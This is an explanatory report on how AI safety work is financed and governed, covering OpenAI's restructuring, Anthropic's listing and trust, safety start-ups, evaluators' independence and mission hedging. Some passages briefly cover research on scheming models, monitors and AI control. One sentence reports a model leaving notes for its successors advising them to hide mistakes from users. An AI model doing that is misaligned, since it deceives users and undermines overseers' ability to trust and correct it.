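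Not For Private Gain describes the result as much better than OpenAI's first proposal but points out gaps. The rule that puts the mission first covers safety and security but not lobbying, where profit and the public interest can also conflict. Part-time directors also can't supervise thousands of engineers unless the committee has its own staff.

Another difficulty is that the people who can stop a release also look after the foundation, whose money is mostly in OpenAI's shares. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, that pays out if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, or about 16.6 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant will encourage the foundation to favour speed over caution. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price at the end of the fifteen years, so delaying one model by a few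 months need not cost the foundation anything.

Critics also disputed the price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, because it was giving up all the profits above the caps. OpenAI pointed to the warrant but did not disclose how many shares it could give the nonprofit. Jennings's office hired its own financial adviser to study the terms and did not object to them. Outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing the size of the warrant and the details of the old caps.

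Microsoft did well out of the negotiations without controlling the board. It no longer had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but it kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, now including any AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Dilution doesn't reduce rights like these, because they come from a contract rather than from share ownership.

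Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would probably need a stock-market listing to raise money for more powerful models. In September 2026 he ruled out a listing that year because he wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the company will be ready in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*). The foundation can keep its right to appoint directors after a listing, but new shareholders will be able to join a vote to remove those directors.

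### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's conditions are unusual because a nonprofit controls the company. An ordinary public benefit corporation isn't controlled by a charity, and the attorney general has no comparable role. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public purpose. The law doesn't require them to put the public purpose first.

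Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent or 2 million dollars' worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2 per cent of the company would have cost about 22 billion dollars. The listing therefore let small foundations sue without joining much larger shareholders.

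Investors who sued directors over a model's release would probably lose. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, as long as a sensible person could have approved it. Directors who released a model after reading conflicting safety reports could easily meet that standard. A lawsuit might still force the company to hand over documents that could be useful to regulators or journalists.

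Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a company can also stop being a public benefit corporation if its directors propose the change and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve. A safety-minded investor who bought shares because of the public purpose may not have enough votes to block the change. Public benefit status gives directors who want to be careful a defence when a shareholder complains about lost profits, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to make directors act carefully.

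### Anthropic's trust and its founders

In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would take its public purpose seriously. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a single Class T share, which pays nothing but, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), generally allows them to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they choose could.

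For the listing, Anthropic also created a Class F share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. Any four founders can decide how to cast its votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

It is less clear who would win if the trustees and the founders disagreed. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can freely choose only three, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president,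 sits on the committee. If Head Topics is right, the trustees need the seventh director's support to form a majority against the founders.

The trustees' powers can also be changed. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes from the listing documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can still overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees get votes on such matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This favours people who have already given up some of the money, though a charity they care about would still gain from a higher share price.

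thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Trustees need not be AI researchers to ask hard questions, but they do need independent advice if they are to judge a claim that a model is safe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test when the public benefit becomes costly, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point.

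The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warned buyers that its decisions might hurt the share price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The share structure makes it easier for him to keep that promise but doesn't require him to keep it.

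Ordinary shareholders can do little to speed up or slow down releases. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the voting Class A shares casts about half a per cent of the votes. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion worth of Anthropic, but according to thezvi their shares carry no ordinary votes. The arrangement prevents investors like these from voting for faster releases, and also prevents Tallinn, or a foundation that shares his worries, from voting for slower ones.

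Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups that serve three-year terms. Each year, even united shareholders could then replace only some of the directors they elect. This would slow down both a hostile buyer and shareholders who wanted to remove a reckless board.

Anthropic will not need another funding round soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and the listing and private sale brought in about $105 billion more. Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in total, nearly all on computing, so about $658 billion must come from customers, lenders or new investors. If customers don't pay enough of it, Anthropic will have to negotiate with lenders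 or investors who can't outvote its founders but can offer less money unless the rules change, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

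## Which safety work investors will pay for

An investor who can't steer a frontier lab can buy shares in a smaller company that sells safety work. Such a company needs customers, or at least a later investor who expects it to find some. Security testers find customers fairly easily, but theorists hardly ever do, so the need for a return rules out some safety-motivated work. Whether investors will fund a particular kind of work depends largely on who would buy it and whether the seller can stop everyone else from getting it free. The billions invested in Safe Superintelligence don't prove that investors will pay for safety work, because its investors are paying for a chance to own part of a superintelligence.

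### Why freely shared knowledge is underfunded

Suppose a team could find a way to detect one kind of deception in AI models for $3 million. Ten AI companies would each gain $1 million from using the method, or $10 million in total. If the team publishes it, all ten can use it for free. No company will pay $3 million for something worth $1 million to it, and each would rather let the others pay. The research may never happen, even though it is worth more than three times its cost.

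Economists call such knowledge a public good. One company can use it without leaving less for others, and after publication nobody can stop those who didn't pay from using it. Markets therefore supply too little of it, however useful it is.

The team could keep its method secret and charge each company $500,000. It would take in $5 million and make a profit of $2 million, which might attract an investor. But any company that refused to pay would go without the method, and outside researchers couldn't check that it worked. Secret findings are also hard to sell, because buyers want to know what they are getting, and once they know, they have little reason to pay. Software and testing services are easier to sell because a customer can judge the results without learning how the seller got them.

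The companies' own gains also leave out everyone else who would be safer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat this as a market failure and give a formula for what an AI project is worth to the firm running it:

value = E − λσ.

E is the firm's expected return, σ measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes that uncertainty. Say a bank expects to make 10 million dollars from an AI agent, with σ at 8 million and λ at 0.5. The project is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 million dollars to the bank. A tool that halved σ would raise this to 8 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to 2 million for it. Suppose the agent could also do 50 million dollars' worth of damage to people who can't make the bank pay. The bank's calculation doesn't include that damage, so a tool that prevented only that damage would be worth nothing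 to the bank.

Tomei and colleagues think that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' own checks could make firms count more of these costs. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in risky areas, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms. An insurer that charged less to firms with good monitoring would similarly create customers for monitoring. Insurance can't do this for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover, and Tomei and colleagues don't argue that markets alone can protect society.

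### From security testing to policy research

| Kind of work | Who might pay | What the seller can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | AI companies and businesses that use AI | Records of past attacks and experienced staff |
| Monitoring | Businesses that run AI agents | Software and data on how agents fail |
| Interpretability tools | AI companies and scientists | Software, though rivals can copy published methods |
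| Evaluations for dangerous behaviour | A few AI companies, and governments | Private tests, until the tester publishes them |
| Alignment theory | Donors and governments | Almost nothing after publication |
| Policy research | Donors and governments | Almost nothing, since it must be public to persuade anyone |

Security testing is the easiest safety work to sell because an attack hurts the customer directly. On 25 August 2026, Alice (2026) announced a $140 million funding round led by Apax Digital and said it had close to $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Alice's researchers attack models with malicious prompts and tasks before release, for customers including Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It also sells tests and filters to businesses that want a model to follow their own rules. Competitors would find it hard to copy its private collection of real attacks, built over nearly a decade.

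Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that estimates of Alice's value in this round range from $700 million to almost $1 billion. Even the highest estimate is only about ten times its yearly revenue, so investors could judge it much as they would any fast-growing software company. Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, still earns some of its revenue from work like its earlier tracking of fraud and extremism for online platforms. Within AI safety, its investors have mostly funded protection against misuse, data leaks and agents that overstep their instructions.

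Another kind of testing is meant to find accidental failures. Safe Intelligence, founded by a professor at Imperial College London, raised £4 million for software that checks how a machine-learned component responds to changes in its input, such as every change of light a sunset could produce, according to Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. Founder Lodge's *Safe Intelligence* dates the round to 21 February 2025. The natural customers are manufacturers who have to show that a camera-based system won't fail at dusk. Such a check would be much harder to write for a chatbot, because nobody can list all the inputs that matter.

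Monitoring software watches AI agents while they work and warns someone, or steps in, when they misbehave. A business that lets an agent edit its code or move its money has a reason to pay for this every month. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers don't want), first studied the problem with grant money. In December 2025 it was one of 11 recipients of more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grant was for research on monitors that can catch a scheming agent without looking inside the model. A month later Apollo announced that it was setting up a team to sell monitoring. Donors had helped pay for the research while its outcome was uncertain, and investors could come in once there was something to sell.

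Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Goodfire makes tools for this, and NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures*, an online deal tracker, lists a 150 million dollar Series B for the company on 5 February 2026. Customers don't have to be worried about dangerous AI to find Goodfire's tools useful. The Arc Institute, a biology research group, worked with the company to find out what a model trained on DNA had learned. A tool that finds a gene's signature in a model might also help find signs of deception, but the biologists don't need to check whether it does.

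Evaluations for dangerous behaviour measure whether a model can, for example, help design a weapon or escape its developers' control. Only a few companies train models that need the most serious of these tests, though governments may also buy the tests. The public benefits most if the tester publishes the results, but a bad result can embarrass the customer who paid for it. Laws can add to demand, as the European Union's AI Act does by requiring tests of some general-purpose models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) predicts that companies will develop evaluations partly to satisfy regulators. Apollo says demand for its evaluations is growing quickly, so evaluations may turn out to be easier to sell than interpretability tools.

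Alignment theorists ask questions such as what a training method would have to guarantee before anyone could trust the result. They mostly produce papers that anyone can read. The Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme, has made its first 60 awards, and UK AISI lists OpenAI as the source of £5.6 million of the project's £27 million. The project pays for work in fields far from the software business, such as game theory and computational complexity. OpenAI contributed because outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The backers also include the Safe AI Fund, a venture fund for safety companies, so at least one investor that specialises in safety supports alignment theory through a grant programme.

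Some ideas that begin as safety research do become very profitable. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it also made chatbots far more helpful. But a theorist can't count on this, and a competitor who reads the paper may make the money instead.

Policy research is probably the hardest safety work to sell. If a study finds that a new law would prevent accidents, everybody benefits whether or not they paid for the study. Companies that the law would help or hurt might pay a good deal, but they would want a particular answer. A government or foundation can commission the work honestly, but neither expects a financial return.

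### What AI companies research themselves

AI companies employ their own safety researchers, so outside money does most good where those companies have little reason to spend theirs. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found that 69 fell into four groups. Of all 80 papers, 39 per cent were about better ways of training models on human feedback, 24 per cent about interpretability (mostly from Anthropic), 13 per cent about robustness to unusual inputs and 11 per cent about safety evaluations.

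The researchers then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its models more useful. Human feedback does all three. It stops a chatbot from insulting people or giving illegal advice, and makes it better at answering questions. Even within this area, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer techniques that are nearly ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

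They identified three subjects that companies had neglected and would probably keep neglecting. The first was deliberately building small models that show bad behaviour, such as deception, to study it. Only one of the 80 papers did this. A company may fear that such a model would encourage regulators, or help a plaintiff prove that the company knew its products could be dangerous. The second, which no papers covered, was harm from interactions between several companies' AI systems, where it may be unclear whom to blame. The third was designing AI that is safe from the start, perhaps with a mathematical proof. LawZero now does this kind of work with public money.

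The count left out unpublished work, which probably included much of the research on resisting attacks, since publishing a defence can help the attacker. It also missed DeepMind's papers on how AI systems cooperate, which fell outside the search, and it ended in mid-2024. It included no papers on controlling a model that might be working against its developer, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its code. Delaney and colleagues did not list control among the subjects likely to stay neglected, and businesses now have a commercial reason to buy something similar because they have given agents much more to do.

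### Funds that invest only in safety

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund, which puts 100,000 dollars into each young company it chooses. McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* reports that the fund invests through a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity, with a 10 million dollar cap. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, the accelerator created the agreement in 2013 so that investors could pay at once and receive shares when the company next sells some at an agreed price. A SAFE isn't a loan, and the company owes no interest. Dowd's (2026) *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* reports that 93 per cent of the earliest funding rounds in the second quarter of 2026 used a SAFE, based on the records of Carta, which tracks start-up ownership.

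The cap protects the early investor if the company becomes expensive. Let V be the company's agreed value in the next round, before the new money goes in. Superscout, a directory of investors, lists the fund's cap as post-money, which means that the 10 million includes the money from the company's SAFEs. Just before the new investors get their shares, the fund's percentage is

100,000 ÷ (V or 10 million, whichever is lower).

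Suppose V is 40 million dollars. The cap applies, so the fund gets 1 per cent. The new investors then pay 10 million for 20 per cent of the company, which is now worth 50 million, and the fund's share falls to 0.8 per cent, worth 400,000 dollars. Without the cap, the fund would have received a quarter as many shares, worth the 100,000 it paid. If V is only 5 million, the cap has no effect and the fund gets 2 per cent. If new investors then pay 1.25 million for 20 per cent of the company, the fund ends up with 1.6 per cent of 6.25 million, or 100,000 dollars.

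Even with such small stakes, the fund needs some companies to sell for large sums. Suppose later rounds halve its 0.8 per cent stake and one company in ten succeeds. To break even on average, the fund would need each success to return 1 million dollars, so the company would have to sell for 250 million. If the fund wanted 25 per cent a year over five years, the company would have to sell for more than 760 million. Ralston has not disclosed the fund's size or its backers, so outsiders can't tell what return the backers expect. But even a patient backer would have to pass over a useful safety tool that could never sell for more than 20 million dollars.

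SAFE investors have no governance rights until their money turns into shares, according to Stripe's *SAFE forms*, and even then 1 per cent of the votes would give the fund little power. Ralston's influence therefore comes mostly from helping the founders. He offers weekly meetings, coaching on applications to Y Combinator and introductions to other investors. In *Accelerating Safely*, his announcement of the fund, he also promises to help founders "make something their customers want".

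Juniper Ventures in San Francisco invests in what it calls AI assurance, meaning products that help people trust an AI system or show that it deserves trust. It started its first fund in 2024. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, says its venture arm has committed 2.5 million dollars to the second. That fund's first three investments were Apollo; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for organisations with sensitive data. DNV may sell AI certification itself one day, so it could benefit from what it learns from these companies even if their shares do badly.

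Juniper also looks for founders through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* lists Juniper's interests, including energy, computer hardware, interpretability, audits and insurance.

Lionheart Ventures focuses on AI and mental health technology. According to St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures*, the firm looks for founders who could affect humanity on a large scale "while generating attractive returns". A company that helped the public without generating such returns would therefore not qualify.

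Halcyon Futures can be more flexible because it makes grants as well as investments. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists projects Halcyon would like to see, including ways to stop thieves from copying a trained model and to monitor large computer clusters using public information. A monitoring project like this might never find a customer, but Halcyon could still give it a grant. If a project has a market, Halcyon's venture arm can buy shares in the company developing it. In January 2026 it joined a 3.6 million euro funding round for the British cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security, according to Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026).

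### When customers choose the research

A founder may start a company to find out whether advanced models are deceiving people, then discover that customers will pay to stop a chatbot revealing credit card numbers. The company needs income to raise its next round, so the founder moves two engineers to the credit card problem, and later six more. After a few years, even if nobody chose to abandon the mission, the company may be doing honest and useful work that has little to do with whether models deceive people.

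The specialist funds make this easier by defining safety broadly. Ralston's list of companies he would like to back includes makers of tools for forecasting and for negotiating trade deals. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he describes several companies the Safe AI Fund has backed. Lucid Computing proves where an AI model is running, which could help a government enforce limits on advanced chips. The AI Underwriting Company writes insurance standards for agents. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from hackers. All three may be good investments, but only the first two do much about the dangers of powerful AI beyond what an ordinary security fund would do.

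Ralston replies that safety must be profitable, because philanthropy and regulation alone can't spread it widely enough. He compares AI with air travel, where decades of careful work made passengers willing to fly, and with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other businesses trust the internet. The comparison is fair for accidents that customers can see and blame on somebody, such as a plane crash, after which airlines lose passengers. But a developer whose model learns to hide its mistakes may not lose customers until much later. Ralston is closer to his critics than his title suggests, since he says that some of the worst dangers, including misaligned systems that could threaten humanity's existence, probably won't be solved by purely profit-driven work.

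Apollo is a research group that is trying to earn money from customers without drifting from its mission. It began in 2023 as a non-profit under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles another group's legal and financial affairs. Apollo Research (2024) reports that in its first year the group showed that a language model could strategically deceive its users under pressure, and that its interpretability team published three papers. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale under its old structure.

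Apollo set up a separate product team for monitoring and promised to spend more on research, evaluations and governance. It also introduced new corporate governance rules to protect its mission. The separate team is a sensible precaution, since it lets researchers keep working on questions that no customer has asked. But both teams share the same funds, so if monitoring sells well and evaluations don't, investors will question why Apollo isn't spending more on sales. The company has kept publishing about scheming so far, but it has been less than a year, which is too soon to judge.

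Luthien, a smaller group that works on controlling coding agents, had more practical reasons to stop being a non-profit. It had won a place on Seldon Lab, an accelerator for safety start-ups that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also complained that grants arrived more slowly than the market was moving, and that it was still waiting for the US tax authority to make donations to it deductible. These problems come from how donors and governments work, and quicker grants might fix some of them. Until then, a group can end up with shareholders partly because it couldn't wait for a decision. LawZero has stayed a non-profit, but it has a Turing Award winner to help it raise money, which few other groups have.

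### Testers who depend on the companies they test

An evaluation company's income can influence its results even if its staff never falsify any data. Suppose the company gets a third of its revenue from each of three AI developers. If it reports that one developer's new model is unsafe and loses the contract, it may have to lay off a third of its staff. It could avoid that by choosing slightly easier tests, which outsiders would struggle to notice. Delaney and colleagues compare this with accounting, where companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and some auditors have been too lenient in order to keep clients. They recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluations regardless of how much AI companies spend on them.

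Testers also depend on AI companies for access, even when someone else pays for their work. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

By November OpenAI had agreed to a pilot in which six Apollo evaluators will do roughly that, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*. They will check whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on later versions. There was already some reason to worry, because during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes for its successors advising them to hide mistakes from users.

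OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data and training records, and let Apollo's evaluators question unfinished versions of a model. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad, and Apollo can publish its own conclusions. But OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, choose which employees Apollo may talk to, and limit how much evidence Apollo publishes. If Apollo concludes that a model is dangerous and OpenAI disagrees, readers might see the conclusion without enough evidence to judge it. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. Apollo has better terms than a tester who sees only the finished product, but it still has a reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to be invited back.

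Companies could pay into a common pool and let someone else choose the testers, so that no single company could punish a bad result by cancelling a contract. The AI Safety Fund works somewhat like this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI developers, manages the fund, which pays for independent research and third-party evaluations. But an industry group still chooses the testers, and the fund is now spending its remaining money on narrowly defined projects, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

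A tester can also protect itself by having many customers. Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and also sells to ordinary businesses, so it could probably survive losing one client. That makes it easier for Alice to give its customers bad news, but the public may not hear that news. When Bloomberg asked Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, which models the company had tested, he declined to answer because the work was confidential.

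## Using profits from AI shares to pay for safety work

Alignment theory and policy research have hardly any customers, so they depend on donations. Donors can try to increase what they give by buying shares in AI companies and donating the profit, which philanthropists call investing to give. The investor doesn't have to influence the company. It helps if somebody else would have bought the same shares, because then the purchase doesn't speed up AI. The strategy only works if the shares rise and the money reaches safety work.

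A donor could fund safety work with profits from any promising shares. The argument for choosing AI shares is that they will probably pay most when safety work most needs money. Choosing investments this way is called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the companies building it will probably become more valuable just as safety work becomes more urgent. If AI stalls, the shares will do badly, but safety work will need the money less.

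### A hedge with two outcomes

Suppose a donor invests 10 million dollars for five years, and fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. An ordinary mix of shares would grow to 20 million dollars either way. AI shares would be worth 35 million after fast progress and 5 million after slow progress, which also averages 20 million. Suppose also that each million spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow.

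| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each million | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of ordinary shares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Good done with ordinary shares | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Value of AI shares | $35 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Good done with AI shares | 105 | 5 | 55 |

The AI shares do more good although they earn no more money on average. If W is the donor's wealth in millions and V is the good each million does, then

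average of W × V = (average W × average V) + covariance of W and V.

The covariance measures how much W and V rise and fall together. It is zero for the ordinary shares and 15 for the AI shares, which is the whole difference between 40 and 55. The donor would do better with AI shares even if those shares paid a quarter less in both outcomes.

This assumes that money is most useful when progress is fast, but money that arrives then may be too late. Researchers take years to train, and a new group needs time to hire them. If each million did only half a unit of good after fast progress, the AI shares would do about 11 units of good on average and the ordinary shares 15. The donor could also give the 10 million away today, which would match the AI shares' 55 units if each million did 5.5 units of good. That is possible if today's grants train the people who will lead the field in five years.

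Other donors with the same idea make the timing worse, because their money arrives at the same time. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly 40 billion dollars a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive 2 billion dollars a year, nearly twenty times what philanthropists spent on safety research in 2024. It could spend some of the money quickly on computing, but it could not find many times more good researchers in a year.

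The hedge can also fail outright. After a serious AI accident, governments might stop companies from training new models, and AI shares would crash just when safety groups needed money most. A donor who owns shares in only one company also risks seeing AI advance quickly while a rival takes the profits.

### From a share to a grant

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its shareholders a chance to pay for safety work with profits from their shares. OpenAI has not listed, and its shareholders can sell only in private deals.

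At first the gain exists only on paper. Anthropic sold its shares at 83 dollars. They opened at 111.50 and closed at 87.64 on the third day of trading, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). On the first day, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding its founders' pledges, were worth about 156 billion dollars at 95 dollars a share. At the third day's close, the same shares were worth about 144 billion.

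Next, the holder needs permission to sell. Companies usually impose a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing shareholders can't sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. Founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5 per cent of the company may have to wait up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal, while other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall a long way before then.

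Tax can take a large part of the gain if the holder sells the shares before donating. Suppose an employee's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth 1 million dollars. If the employee sells them and pays 35 per cent tax, 650,000 dollars is left to donate. If the employee gives the shares to a charity instead, the charity can normally sell them without paying tax and keep the whole million.

The last step is deciding to make a grant. Many donors put their shares in a donor-advised fund, where the money can stay long after they have received the tax deduction. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He still expects people who made money from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they believe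 the technology is both very dangerous and very promising.

The donor may also choose another cause. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly supports global health, to $1 billion. Anthropic has promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco area, and early recipients include a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. These may be excellent uses of the money, but they aren't AI safety work, so a forecast of AI philanthropy can't be treated as a forecast of spending on AI safety.

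### What Anthropic's shareholders have given and promised

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have come closest to making a binding gift. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to an unnamed non-profit so that they would not profit personally. They can no longer spend the gain on themselves, even if their other wealth or their opinions change. The non-profit still has to decide when to sell and what to fund.

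The other large holdings are less certain to become grants. The values below use the offering price of 83 dollars.

| Shares | Approximate value | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares to a company it owns |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Employees have promised the shares, and many must wait to give them |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved shares for them |
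| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw them |
| Jaan Tallinn's stake | $15.6 billion | He decides whether and when to give |

Anthropic's seven founders, who together own about 1.69 billion shares in the company, have each pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at 79.4 billion dollars in October, using the price in the last private funding round. Within a month, the offering price raised that to 112 billion dollars. In its listing documents, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. In January 2026, Dario Amodei explained his pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth.

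The founders would lose little control by giving early. Each can give away 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing and still help decide how to vote the founders' special share. Some charities that own Anthropic shares depend on the company's success but have no say in how it is run. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two agreements in the listing documents permanently give Amodei these charities' votes.

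Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees donate and one for every share from newer employees. About half the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged shares worth about $23 billion, at $95 each, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion more. If both figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-for-one match. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. It will need all of them only if employees donate everything they pledged. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

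The Public Benefit Fund already holds 5 per cent of Anthropic, and the company's board can add another 2 per cent each time the share price rises by half. The next addition could come when the price reaches about 124.50 dollars. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not announced a timetable for spending the money. The fund's first commitment is 200 million dollars to study AI's effects on workers, less than 0.3 per cent of the fund's value.

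Every one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Tallinn's stake by about 190 million dollars, which is more than all philanthropists together spent on AI safety research in 2024. According to The Tech Portal's description of the lock-up, he owns enough of the company to face the longer wait before he can sell.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid out

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit and already owns its stake in OpenAI, so nobody has to donate those shares. American law treats the foundation as a public charity, which exempts it from the minimum yearly payout required of private foundations. For a private foundation with assets of 130 billion dollars, the stake's value in October 2025, that minimum would be about 6.5 billion dollars.

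OpenAI's non-profit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 community groups, about 0.03 per cent of the value of its stake in the company. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called this "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

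In March 2026 the foundation promised to grant 1 billion dollars over the following year. It had already promised 25 billion in October 2025, without setting a deadline. At 1 billion a year, granting the full 25 billion would take 25 years. The money is for health research, the effects of AI on jobs and mental health, and what the foundation calls AI resilience. It is unclear how much will pay for research on controlling advanced systems. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience work.

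The foundation has some excuse for starting slowly. Most of its wealth is in shares that don't trade on a stock market, and in March it was still looking for an executive director to oversee its grants. Rushing to give away 6.5 billion dollars in the first year could have wasted much of it. These reasons will get weaker as the foundation hires staff and OpenAI approaches a listing.

The foundation could also sell some of its shares and still appoint OpenAI's directors. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the foundation to own a wider range of assets in case AI shares crash. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, sees an advantage in tying the foundation's wealth to the company, because the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. He is right about that, but a charity also needs money in years when the company does badly.

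### FTX's stake in Anthropic

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about 500 million dollars in Anthropic. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had said he would give away most of his fortune. The investment was what a mission hedger would want: a large stake, bought when few others wanted it, in a company that became one of the world's most valuable.

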